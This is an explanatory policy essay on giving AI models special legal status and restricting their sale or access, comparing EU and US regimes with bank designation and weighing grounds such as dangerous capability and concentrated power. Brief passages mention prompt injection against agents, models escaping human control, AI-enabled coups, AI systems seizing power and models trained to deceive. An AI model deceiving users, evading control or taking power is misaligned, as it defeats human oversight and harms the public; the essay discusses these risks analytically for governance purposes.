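# Designating AI Systems as Strategically Important and Restricting Their Sale and Public Access

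## What it means to designate an AI system

Designating an AI system means giving it a special legal status, through an official decision or a general rule, because of what it can do, how many people it reaches, or how much money and power are behind it. The developer of a designated system may have to pay for outside audits, show a new system to the government before release, or get permission before foreigners can use it. Regulators have designated the largest banks in a similar way since 2011, and some governments now do the same for AI or propose to.

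No law uses the phrase "strategically important AI system". Anyone proposing or judging such a status has to reason from the most similar legal regimes, which are mostly American and European and mostly very new. These regimes share a structure, but some apply to a model, some to a service and some to a company, and that choice substantially affects how easily a developer can escape the status.

### Models, weights and access

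The models that concern regulators are very large files of numbers, called weights. A developer trains a model by starting with numbers that do nothing useful and adjusting them, over a long computation on specialised chips, until the model answers questions well. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill on the most powerful models, defines a weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how the model turns an input into an output. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Laws write it as a power of ten, so a model trained with 10^26 operations took ten times as much computation as one trained with 10^25.

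Most people use AI models through hosted access, which means the weights stay on computers the developer controls and users send requests over the internet. The developer can withdraw this access at any moment. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company, a leading American developer, received a government order at 5:21 pm on 12 June 2026 to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, including Americans. Fable 5 was three days old, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from RUSI, the London defence and security institute.

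Anyone who has a copy of a model's weights can run the model on their own machines and alter it, including by training away its safeguards, and nobody else can switch it off. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The Chinese company Alibaba does this with Qwen, which RUSI describes as the most downloaded model family on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. If Anthropic had published the weights of Fable 5, the June order would have had little effect, because other people would already have had copies.

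Existing law does not clearly reflect this difference. Export controls were developed for things that cross borders. A company needs an export licence, or government permission, to send a controlled item abroad or release it to a foreign national. Copying the weights to a foreign server looks like an export on any reading of the law. But according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, it is unsettled whether a provider has exported anything when a person abroad sends a prompt and receives a reply. The June order covered use despite this uncertainty.

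### The four parts, in the case of a bank

A designation has a ground, which is the reason for the special status, such as dangerous capability or very wide use. It also has a criterion, which is a measurable feature that shows whether the ground is present, and a threshold, which is the value at which the status applies or officials presume that it does. Finally, it needs a decision-maker and consequences. The most fully developed example is the status of "global systemically important bank" in banking.

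Regulators designate a bank as globally systemically important based on the damage its failure would do to the world's financial system and economy. *Global systemically important banks*, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's rulebook chapter on the method, explicitly excludes the likelihood of failure, so a prudent bank scores the same as a reckless one with the same balance sheet. The Committee's reasoning is partly about incentives. If everyone expects the government to rescue a bank, the bank has reason to take more risk, and others bear the cost.

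Nobody can observe in advance the damage from a failure that has not happened, so the Committee measures stand-ins. It uses 13 indicators in five categories, each category worth 20% of the total: size, cross-border activity, connections with other financial firms, complexity, and how hard it would be for other banks to take over the services of the failed one. For each indicator, supervisors divide the bank's figure by the total for a sample of large banks. Leaving aside one cap, the score is

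score = 10,000 × Σ wᵢ × (bank's amountᵢ ÷ sample totalᵢ)

where the weights wᵢ add up to one. A bank that accounted for 3% of the sample on every indicator would therefore score 300. The threshold is 130, or roughly 1.3% of the sample's activity.

In 2013 the Committee found that the category for hard-to-replace services was raising the scores of banks dominant in payments and custody more than it had intended, so it capped that category at 500 points. By then the criterion no longer matched the reason for designating banks.

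A bank's score largely determines whether it is designated, but supervisors may add a bank that scores below 130. The Committee wants such additions to be rare and supported by documented evidence about the bank's global impact. The Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, then makes the final decision with national authorities, in consultation with the Committee.

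The Financial Stability Board's *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025) gives four consequences of designation: a larger capital buffer to absorb losses, further loss-absorbing resources in case the bank fails, a plan for winding the group up in an orderly way, and stricter supervision. The buffer rises with the bank's score. According to the bucket table in the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)*, a score from 230 to 329 brings an extra 1.5% and a score from 330 to 429 an extra 2%. The Board's 2026 list, published on 25 November, still had 29 names but moved BNP Paribas from the lower band to the higher, as Gandel reported in *BNP Paribas moves up global systemic bank list, capital buffer rises* (2026). The bank has until January 2028 to comply.

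Two features of this scheme matter for designing an AI version. First, a bank can work out its own score, because the Committee publishes the threshold, the sample totals and each bank's indicators. The Committee does this so that banks can see how their own actions change the result, and the rising buffer gives them a reason to become less important. Second, the score is relative, so if the whole industry doubles in size, no bank's score moves. The compute thresholds in AI law are absolute, so more and more models cross them as training runs grow, unless somebody changes the law.

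Article 51 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, uses the same structure to create the status of a general-purpose model with systemic risk. The ground for this status is "high impact capabilities", and the criterion is training compute. The law presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations. This threshold settles most cases, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a model whose capabilities or impact it finds equivalent.

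### Model, service or company

The bank rules apply to the consolidated group (the parent company and its subsidiaries), so a bank gains nothing by shifting business from one subsidiary to another. AI has no such obvious unit for rules to cover. Lawmakers have used the model, the service and the company as the unit, and each has a different weakness.

The model is the natural thing to designate when the worry is dangerous capability, because the capability is in the weights. But a model is a file that people can copy, train further or rename, so a rule has to define when the result is still the same model. The June order took a crude approach and named two products; Anthropic said that access to its other models would continue. A designation tied to a name does not automatically cover the next version. The US House of Representatives' bill is more careful. Its threshold of 10^26 operations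 counts the original training run plus any later fine-tuning (further training on a smaller body of data) or other substantial modification that the developer applies to an earlier model, so a developer cannot reset the count by calling the last stage a new model. Read literally, this may cover more than its drafters want, since a small firm that fine-tunes someone else's open-weight model would seem to have nearly all of the original compute counted toward its total.

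Copies of a model are harder to cover because the bill places its duties on the entity that trained the model or began to train it. The definition does not clearly cover someone who only downloads the weights and runs them.

A service is the product that people use. Designating a service suits concerns about influence because reach, the number of people or businesses that use a model, is easiest to count at that level. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, as Hajdari reported in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026). The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and ChatGPT's search function had about 159 million.

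The Commission designated ChatGPT, which it described as a "hybrid service" because the chatbot searches the web for some answers and not for others. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that the 159 million users are only some of the product's European users, and that most people use ChatGPT for chat. They read the decision as not separating the two functions, much as the Commission earlier designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its messaging. They think ChatGPT's developer, OpenAI, may also have to assess the chat function, as a "related system", when the duties begin in January 2027, but they leave the point open. The underlying model has no status under this law, so a small product that another company built on the same weights would fall outside it.

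A company could also split a service deliberately to stay below a user threshold. To get below 45 million users, OpenAI would have to break ChatGPT's search function into at least four products with no users in common. That is hardly practical, but a company with 60 million users might be tempted to split its service. A neighbouring EU law, the Digital Markets Act, addresses this for the dominant platforms it calls gatekeepers. Its Article 13, reproduced on Prighter's *Anti-circumvention* page, forbids a company to split a service by contractual, commercial, technical or any other means to stay under the law's thresholds. An AI designation based on the number of users would need a similar clause.

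The advantage of designating a company is that it can be held responsible for compliance, and its accounts show its revenue and spending. The FRONTIER Act therefore adds company tiers to its model threshold. A "large" frontier developer has had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the preceding 36 months. For a "very large" developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. For both tiers, the bill counts affiliates together with the developer, as banking regulation does with consolidated groups.

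However, a designated developer or its assets can be sold. If a larger group buys the developer, the affiliate rule also counts the group's money. If the developer stays independent and sells only the model's weights, the buyer again has not trained the model. An exclusive licence, which gives one party alone the right to use or resell a model, could shift control in much the same way without a sale of the company. Any status meant to govern who controls a powerful model has to cover these transactions expressly.

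### The nearest existing regimes

Three American instruments are relevant alongside the two European ones. Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, created the category of "covered frontier model" in June 2026 for models that pass a classified threshold of cyber capability. The second instrument is export licensing, an older power that the Commerce Department used for the June order to Anthropic. The third, the FRONTIER Act, is only a bill. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) page listed it as pending in a House committee, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office sets out its duties and emergency powers.

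| Regime | Object | Ground | Decision-maker | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU model with systemic risk | Model | High-impact capabilities | Automatic presumption above 10^25 operations; the Commission can add others | Extra duties to test the model and reduce its risks |
| EU very large online search engine | Service | Influence through wide reach | European Commission | Yearly risk assessments, independent audits, data access for researchers |
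| US covered frontier model | Model | Advanced cyber capability | Director of the National Security Agency | Voluntary government preview of up to 30 days |
| US export licensing | Release of an item, here a named model, to foreigners | National security | Commerce Department | No foreign access without a licence |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Company, through the models it trains | Catastrophic risk | Thresholds in the statute; Secretary of Commerce for emergency orders | Published safety framework and outside audits; temporary suspension of a model in an emergency |

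The table understates a large difference in how much an outsider can know. A developer can look up the European thresholds and the ones in the bill, but not the American cyber threshold. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the executive order leaves it to the agencies to define a covered frontier model, and warns that coverage could have gaps if major developers decline to take part. EU officials, by contrast, have published statutory powers to examine models, and RUSI regards this difference as arguably the central issue.

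A government's power to restrict a model can also go beyond the powers attached to its designation. The executive order rules out mandatory licensing of new models and offers developers only a voluntary preview, through which they and the government can choose "trusted partners" to receive a restricted model early. Ten days after the president signed it, the Commerce Department sent a letter that made two models unavailable to everyone, even though the voluntary arrangement covered the same sort of model at the time. S&P Global reported that this kind of letter needs no formal sign-off from the State, Defense or Energy departments. The FRONTIER Act would narrow this power somewhat by making its own emergency orders the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could presumably still issue an export order on some other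 national-security ground.

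## Which grounds justify special status, and what each calls for

Anyone who wants to restrict a model needs to say which harm they hope to prevent, because a measure that reduces one harm can easily make another worse. Three questions help check whether a restriction suits the harm. Does the harm come from the model itself or from particular uses of it? Would a sale or wider access make it worse? Would the restriction reduce it, given that people can often turn to another model?

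Governments and scholars have proposed about seven grounds for special status: dangerous capability, societal influence, the dependence of essential services on AI, concentrated power, national advantage, private funding and public funding.

### Dangerous capability

The argument from dangerous capability has four premises:

1. The model gives substantial help with grave harm, such as breaking into computer systems or making a biological weapon.
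2. Some people with access would use it for this, and the developer's safeguards would not stop all of them.
3. Other defences are not ready.
4. A limit on access would keep the model, and anything as good, away from those people for long enough to matter.

Most of the disagreement is about whether a limit can last long enough. The usual test case is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026 that could find and exploit unknown software flaws largely on its own. Anthropic gave it only to selected companies and institutions. In *Why Is Cutting-Edge AI Not Made Available to the General Public?*, Tanabe (2026) took this restriction as a sign that access to AI may split into two tiers.

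Such harm usually needs a human attacker, so in one sense it comes from how the model is used. But the attacker's new ability comes from the weights, where only the developer can do much about it. Ritchie makes this argument in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* about models that help someone hack a bank or make a biological weapon, and about models that might escape human control, where there may be no one to punish for misuse.

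Wider access adds defenders as well as attackers. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan note that automated tools have for years been better than people at finding software flaws. Anyone could download these tools, and defenders made them a core part of their work, helped by their deeper access to the systems they were testing. The early internet was much less secure, and for a while 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. Kapoor and Narayanan think AI might upset the balance between attackers and defenders again.

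Restricting a model mostly delays wider access to its capabilities. Kapoor and Narayanan put the gap between the best models and publicly available ones at a few months at most, and they point out that AI has no physical bottleneck like the enriched uranium that nuclear weapons need. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) cites an estimate by the researcher Nathan Lambert that open models lag by six to nine months. With that lag, an open equivalent of Mythos would appear between October 2026 and January 2027, counting from April 2026.

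A delay of a few months can help a great deal if defenders use it to fix software flaws. However, finding flaws is faster than fixing them, and the Stimson Center notes that the US administration proposed cutting $700 million from the 2027 budget of CISA, the federal cyber defence agency. A short delay probably helps less against biological weapons, because there is no equivalent of a software patch. Governments can do more at later steps, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA, which helps whichever model the attacker used.

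Dangerous capability supports a temporary limit on access, with an end date and a list of repairs to make in the meantime. It gives little reason to stop a sale of the company unless the buyer would weaken the safeguards or pass on the weights.

### Influence and dependence

A model that hundreds of millions of people consult can shape what they believe, what they buy and how they vote. Its developer can change the answers for everyone at once, and a user who sees only their own conversations is unlikely to notice a slant. If users also rarely check the answers elsewhere, the public has good reason to want the model inspected.

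This harm comes from the scale of use, so the same model with a thousand users would hardly matter. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) gives the example of a leading language model whose systematic bias would distort hiring, lending and content moderation at the same time. Wider access to that model would spread the bias further, though wider access to its competitors might reduce it.

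Withdrawing the model would be a poor remedy. Millions of people would lose a useful service because of an error that an audit could have found, and many would move to another model that might have the same bias. Withdrawal would also give officials power over what people can read and write. The Cato Institute (2026) warns that a government could use approval of AI models to punish companies it dislikes, and thinks the risk is especially high for products people use for expression. A model's influence is a better reason for scrutiny than for withdrawal, including outside audits and data for researchers. It is also some reason to review a change of owner, since a buyer may want the model in order to change its answers.

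Essential services can depend on a model that is neither very capable nor very persuasive. If many hospitals, payment firms and public offices run on one model and cannot replace it quickly, its failure would harm people who never chose to use it. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) compares widely deployed AI systems with large financial institutions for this reason. One of its examples is prompt injection, where text on a web page tricks an AI agent into acting against its user. Such an attack could disrupt systems across the economy even if the model had no dangerous ability of its own.

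This problem gets worse as more organisations rely on a single model. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor compare it with the worms that attacked Microsoft Windows in the 2000s, when a very large number of computers shared the same flaws. A licensing system that left only two or three approved models would increase the danger.

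If a system is designated because users depend on it, restricting it suddenly would cause the harm that the designation is meant to prevent. RUSI observed that users in allied countries lost access to two Anthropic models overnight when the June 2026 order led the company to switch them off. A hospital that had built its records system on either model would have needed a substitute immediately. Dependence therefore calls for notice periods, tested substitutes and a duty to keep the service running, including after a sale.

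### Concentrated power

A very capable model that does exactly what its controllers ask can still give them power over everyone else. There is a case for public control if they alone have the model and no court, competitor or electorate can correct them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that concentrated influence alone does not establish a catastrophe, and that anyone who predicts one has to explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail.

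*AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson and co-authors at the research organisation Forethought, tries to give this explanation. People who seize a state have usually needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, and AI that could do their work would remove an important check. The report identifies three risk factors: AI systems that are personally loyal to an institution's leaders, secret loyalties built into a system, and exclusive access to the strongest capabilities in areas such as strategy, persuasion and weapons development.

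A reply from May 2026, *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos?*, applies the argument to Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos. Under Project Glasswing, companies including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase could use Mythos to repair their own systems. This makes a coup harder in one respect, because plotters would have fewer flaws to exploit, for example in autonomous military systems. But it also lets one company decide which infrastructure deserves protection and whom to trust. Fortune (2026) made the same complaint, although Anthropic said it was consulting the US government.

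Wider access does not fully solve the problem either. According to the reply, similar capabilities are likely to reach competitors and eventually open models, and a smaller group could then cause serious disruption at a critical moment. Wider access therefore reduces the first holder's advantage but also gives capabilities to plotters who had none. Which effect is larger depends on how well others have secured their systems by then.

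A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argued that a human coup could also make it easier for AI systems to seize power for themselves, because the plotters would have to trust the systems to carry out the coup and could not easily use people to control them. Other researchers worry more about slower processes. In an interview that Qureshi summarised, Rose Hadshar of Forethought said that rising economic inequality and a declining ability to understand the world could be as dangerous as a deliberate seizure of power. A ban on exclusive licences would do fairly little about either trend.

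Governments can concentrate power too, and designation can help them do it. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* criticises the US executive order on frontier models for this. The order leaves "trusted partner" undefined and sets no limit on how long partners' early access can last, which gives the White House leverage over the market and leading developers a way to keep out competitors. A public project could concentrate power further. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a US-led project with allied countries and private companies, and concedes that it might reduce the number of frontier projects from perhaps four to one. It adds that rising costs are already concentrating development in very few hands.

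This ground supports barring exclusive deals, giving several independent organisations access, and publishing criteria that people can challenge. It does not require giving everyone the model. Schneier, in *Mythos Sets the World on Edge*, proposes independent audits, mandatory disclosure of performance data, and funded access for academic and civil-society researchers, so that developers are not the only judges of their own work.

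### National advantage

Some officials want to keep the best models at home because they think that a country is safer when its developers are ahead and that foreign access narrows their lead. That loss of relative position is the harm, and it can happen even if nobody misuses the model. Selling the weights to a foreign competitor would clearly narrow the lead further. Hosted access gives away less because the developer can withdraw it, although a competitor can train a cheaper imitation on the model's replies, which is called distillation.

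Cutting off hosted access looks like a poor way to keep a lead. RUSI expects it to push other governments towards their own models or Chinese open ones, and notes that Singapore's national AI programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen. The Economist's *America should not imprison frontier AI* criticised the US government for seeming to make up rules as it went along and for putting Americans' access before foreigners'. Access restrictions also don't affect some areas of competition. Lawfare points to China's strength in manufacturing, where its share of global value added is on course to reach about 45% by 2030.

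National advantage can also conflict with security. Leicht suggests in *Cut Off* that an intelligence agency with a stock of undisclosed software flaws would like to know which of them a new model can find, so it can use them before anyone repairs them. A hospital and the agency might both support early restrictions on the model, but the hospital would want the flaws fixed quickly, while the agency would prefer them to stay open a little longer. If a designation gives such an agency the first look at a model, it should also require the agency to report the flaws it finds.

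### Private and public money

Large private investment shows that people expect a model to matter, but the investment itself harms nobody, so it works better as a criterion for coverage than as a ground for special status. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest covering any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. They argue that spending changes more slowly than models do, that legislators without technical training can understand it, and that a high threshold exempts small firms.

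Funding is a reasonable trigger for disclosure and audits but a weak reason to block a sale or public release, because investors can be wrong and an expensive model may be mediocre. Banning new investors could also leave a developer dependent on one rich backer, which would concentrate power further.

The argument from public funding is about fairness. If taxpayers paid for the research or computing behind a model, they arguably deserve some of the benefit, and an exclusive sale might deny it to them. This applies whether or not the model is dangerous. The strength of the claim depends on how much the public paid and on what terms, and a small grant hardly entitles a government to veto a takeover. The obvious remedy is a condition in the funding contract, such as access for public bodies or a ban on exclusive resale.

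A government that owns part of an AI developer has a conflict of interest when it decides whether to designate that developer's competitors. RUSI notes that President Trump has favoured taking stakes in AI companies, after a deal for 10% of the chipmaker Intel.

### Where the grounds conflict

| Ground | Remedy that fits | Remedy that backfires |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability | Temporary limits on access while defenders make repairs | Immediate open release; a long restriction that replaces the repairs |
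| Societal influence | Audits, data for researchers, review of a new owner | Withdrawal of the service; official approval of its answers |
| Dependence of essential services | Notice, tested substitutes, continuity of service | Sudden suspension; a short list of approved models |
| Power concentrated in a company | Bar on exclusive deals; access for several independent organisations | A partner list that the developer alone controls |
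| Power concentrated in a government | Published criteria, appeals, time limits | Secret criteria; a single state-led project |
| National advantage | Protection of the weights against theft and transfer | Cutting off allies' hosted access |
| Private funding | Disclosure and audits for the company | A ban on new investors |
| Public funding | Access and resale terms in the funding contract | Government shares in a company that the same officials regulate |

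The sharpest conflict is between dangerous capability, which favours narrower access, and concentrated power, which usually favours wider access. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor call a related tension "inescapable" and doubt that compromise will work. Controls that might contain a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) would also concentrate the market, while open models that spread power might allow one to escape control. But a compromise seems possible for a single model over a few months.

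Suppose a developer trains a model called Kestrel that finds exploitable flaws in hospital and banking software faster than any expert team. No competitor has anything similar, and an open model will probably match it in eight months. A large cloud company offers to buy an exclusive licence and promises to keep Kestrel away from the public.

The licence would look attractive if dangerous capability were the only concern, because one careful holder is easier to watch than fifty. But it would also let the cloud company learn about flaws in its competitors' systems and decide which hospitals to warn. Immediate public release would end this advantage, but would also give attackers the model before anyone had repaired the flaws.

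The developer would do better to keep the weights, refuse the exclusive licence, and offer hosted access for defensive work to every software supplier, bank and security firm that meets published criteria. An outside body would hear appeals from rejected applicants. Fifty users might leak more than one would, so this option is slightly worse than the exclusive licence at containing dangerous capabilities, but it is far better at preventing concentration of power.

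The restriction also needs an end date. If the main suppliers need four months to repair the most serious flaws, each extra month after that probably prevents fewer attacks, while the partners keep their advantage over everyone else. The restriction should lapse at that point unless someone can show which repairs are still outstanding. Some may well be, since small hospitals are often slow to install updates.

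These conclusions depend heavily on how soon an open model will catch up and how long defences will take. If an open model will match Kestrel in six weeks, the arrangement is hardly worth setting up. The case for a long restriction is much stronger if the danger is biological, defences will take three years and no open model is close. But three years of privileged access to such a model would give those who have it a great deal of power, so outside control over the terms would also matter more.

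### The case for regulating uses instead

Stoica (2026), in *We don’t imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime*, argues that regulators should monitor how AI systems behave in use and hold people responsible for actual harm, rather than mainly regulate capability. Stoica, a Berkeley professor who co-founded several AI and data companies, reasons that everyone is capable of crime and that the law punishes people for what they do. Stoica also argues that no test before release can cover every task, tool and setting in which a general-purpose model will be used, including tools that do not exist yet.

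Kapoor and Narayanan also object that limits on release are unfair because they burden companies that build tools, and the many people who would use them well, for what a few criminals might do. They recall that the US government once put export controls on encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations reversed these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

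The comparison with people is weaker than it seems. Someone who learns to break into banks is still one person, whereas anyone with a model's weights and enough computers can run thousands of copies of it. The law also requires people to qualify before they do some activities, including driving and practicing medicine, which are two of Stoica's own examples.

Rules on uses can also be more burdensome than they sound. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss a 2025 Texas bill that would have required impact assessments wherever AI materially affected decisions about jobs, loans and similar matters. On their reading, a business that posted a job advertisement on social media might have needed an assessment, because an algorithm chooses who sees the post. Rules on uses would also miss a model that had learned during training to deceive people, since its users could rarely detect or fix this.

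Stoica wants obligations to grow with a system's impact, autonomy and exposure. Someone would still have to decide which systems rank high on each, and that is a mild form of special status. Rules on how a system is used seem adequate for much of the harm from influence, because there is usually time to notice and correct it. They work badly when a release cannot be undone or when the problem is that one party controls the model. The case against special status is therefore a strong argument against long restrictions on access, but a much weaker one against audits or a ban on exclusive licences.

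### Does the EU treat capability as a risk in itself?

The EU's definition of systemic risk raises a narrower objection. According to the European Commission's *Recital 111*, which explains the AI Act's reasoning, systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 3(65) likewise defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to" high-impact capabilities.

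Hacker and colleagues call this a conceptual error. Older and smaller models can also do widespread harm, as image generators did when people used them to make fake nude pictures of others. Finance scholars look for systemic risk in how institutions interact, rather than judging it by a bank's sophistication alone. Under the EU definition, an older model may also stop counting as "most advanced" when a better one appears, even though just as many people use the older one in the same ways.

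The best reply is that the law requires more than high capability. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread through products that others build on the model. Hacker and colleagues read high capability as necessary but not sufficient, so on their reading a very advanced model with near-perfect safeguards might not qualify. Under the recital, a model can alternatively qualify through its reach. A provider can also ask the European Commission to reassess a designated model.

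In practice, the presumption above 10^25 operations still determines most classifications, and it measures neither reach nor safeguards. Hacker and colleagues do not object to a threshold as such, since a legislature may want a clear rule, want to spare small companies, or have too few inspectors to examine every model. They think the law should state these reasons openly and define systemic risk separately from the list of models that carry extra duties. Regulators could then still treat a widely used older model as a systemic risk and require continuity plans for it, without having to argue that it is among the world's most capable.

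## Measuring capability

A law that gives dangerous models special status needs a way to identify them, preferably before anyone outside the company can use them. Legislators in Brussels and Washington have mostly chosen training compute, because models trained with more compute have generally been more capable and a company knows roughly how much it will use before training starts. But compute has become a much weaker predictor of capability since the EU set its threshold, and none of the proposed replacements is reliable enough to use alone.

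### Counting training compute

For a language model, a decent estimate needs only two numbers. One is the number of parameters, N, which is another name for the weights. The other is the number of tokens in the training text, D, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Training compute is then approximately

C = 6 × N × D

To read one token, the model multiplies each weight by an input and adds the result to a running total, which is two operations per weight. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more, so training takes about six operations per weight for each token.

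For a model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens of text, the formula gives 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25 operations. That is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 and below the 10^26 in American proposals. With the same amount of text, a model would cross the EU threshold at about 111 billion parameters and the American one at about 1.1 trillion.

The estimate can be badly wrong if N counts the wrong parameters. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for any given token, and N should include only those. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 50 billion at a time would need about 4.5 × 10^24 operations to train on 15 trillion tokens, which is below both thresholds. An outsider who knew only the advertised size would estimate 9 × 10^25, which is 20 times too high. Developers usually keep the true figures secret for competitive reasons,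 so a regulator depends on what they report.

Compute still has practical advantages. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, points out in an article written with Google DeepMind's policy staff that companies decide roughly how much compute to use before training begins, that auditors can check the amount afterwards, and that it can be compared across companies.

### Article 51 and Annex XIII

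Article 51 of the EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities, but it also lets regulators judge capabilities with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies", including benchmarks. The European Commission can designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, however little compute its training used, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.

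For such a decision the Commission has to consider the criteria in Annex XIII:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data, for example in tokens;
- training compute, or stand-ins for it such as the cost, duration or energy use of training;
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences, and the state of the art for each;
- results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including how many tasks the model can do without further training, how autonomously it works and which tools it can use;
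- its reach among businesses and the number of registered end-users.

The annex does not weight the criteria, and it sets no thresholds apart from a presumption about business users. Unlike a bank, the developer of a model trained with 8 × 10^24 operations cannot calculate a score and can only guess whether the Commission would find the model's capabilities "equivalent". This uncertainty comes with a power meant for cases nobody foresaw, and it seems acceptable if the Commission uses the power rarely and gives its reasons.

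### ESM3 and the models that do not speak

ESM3, a family of protein-design models from EvolutionaryScale, may be the strongest candidate for designation below the compute threshold. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, divided the making of a biological weapon into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judged that ESM3 could plausibly make four of them easier. They want the Commission to use its power to designate ESM3 under Article 51, since the model was trained with fewer than 10^25 operations.

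They also conclude that the law does not currently cover ESM3, mainly because of the kind of output it produces rather than the compute threshold. Only a general-purpose model can be a model with systemic risk. The Commission's guidelines suggest treating a model as general-purpose if it used more than 10^23 operations and can generate language, on the theory that language lets a model communicate, store knowledge and reason in a way no other kind of output does. ESM3 outputs proteins, and the guidelines give a model trained to simulate physical systems as an example of one outside the law.

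Qureshi and colleagues fairly reply that the guidelines are not binding and the Act itself is vaguer. Under its recitals, a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as displaying significant generality, and the smallest ESM3 model has 1.4 billion. They also think the mention of biological sequences in Annex XIII shows that legislators had biological risks in mind. This last point is weaker than it looks, because the annex applies only to models that are already general-purpose, so its drafters may have been thinking of a chatbot that can also process DNA sequences.

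The paper's arithmetic is also inconsistent. It gives 1.07 × 10^24 operations as the training compute of the smallest model, which anyone can download, but the same sentence gives that model 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion training tokens, which imply about 6.5 × 10^21 operations. The larger number almost certainly belongs to the biggest ESM3, which has 98 billion parameters and is available only through the company's servers. If so, the open model falls below the EU's systemic-risk threshold by a factor of about 1,500, rather than just under it, and below the Commission's mark for a general-purpose model by a factor of about 15.

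This weakens the legal argument for the open model but somewhat strengthens the broader one. If a model that small gives meaningful help with biological weapons, no compute threshold a legislature would consider could catch it without also catching thousands of harmless models. Whether it does is disputed. The authors rated the steps by their own judgement from the model's documentation, without experiments, and they cite other researchers who think today's biological tools add little to the real risk.

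The paper cites no earlier case in which the Commission designated a model below the compute threshold. A decision on ESM3 would also come too late for the open version, though it could still matter for the larger models and later ones. The paper's most thorough remedy would amend Article 51 to let the Commission designate any model that meets the Annex XIII criteria, whether or not it is general-purpose. A new law based on dangerous capability should probably start there, since a model's specialty can be what makes it dangerous.

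### Why compute has become a weaker guide

Compute thresholds catch too many models and miss some of the important ones. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast that between 103 and 306 models will have been trained with more than 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 with more than 10^26. A status meant for a few exceptional models would then cover a large part of the industry. They also forecast that a relative threshold, covering any model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, would capture a steadier 14 to 16 new models a year. But this threshold would drop older models that are still just as dangerous.

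The misses are harder to fix because they come from changes in how companies train models. Training now has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. In post-training, the developer refines the model, increasingly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces the behavior that scores well. According to Epoch AI, when the EU drafted its law, pretraining accounted for 90 to 99% of total training compute, and the total was a reasonable guide to capability.

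Epoch's first objection to relying on that total now is that an operation in one stage of training can improve a model far more than an operation in the other. OpenAI's o1 was probably its earlier GPT-4o with extra training in reasoning, which Epoch guesses took less than 10% of the original pretraining compute. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on a test of graduate-level science and from 50% to 95% on a set of hard mathematics problems. Some of the gain came from letting the model think for longer when answering, which uses no training compute. Epoch thinks the scores would hardly have moved if OpenAI had used the same number of operations for more pretraining.

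Companies also use compute that the law may not count. One example is distillation, in which a "student" model is trained to imitate a larger "teacher". DistilBERT, an early student, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the compute. Suppose a company trains a teacher with 3 × 10^26 operations, keeps it in-house, and sells a student that took 2 × 10^25. If the law counts only the student's own training, the product is well below a 10^26 threshold, although most of what it can do came from a model above it. Much the same applies to training text written by other models, and to the separate models that grade answers during reinforcement learning. The EU counts the compute used to generate such text, but the Biden administration's executive order, which is no longer in force, did not.

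A model's capabilities also depend on the tools it can use. A coding assistant that can run programs and search the web is more capable than the same model in a plain chat window, but adding these tools does not change the model's training compute.

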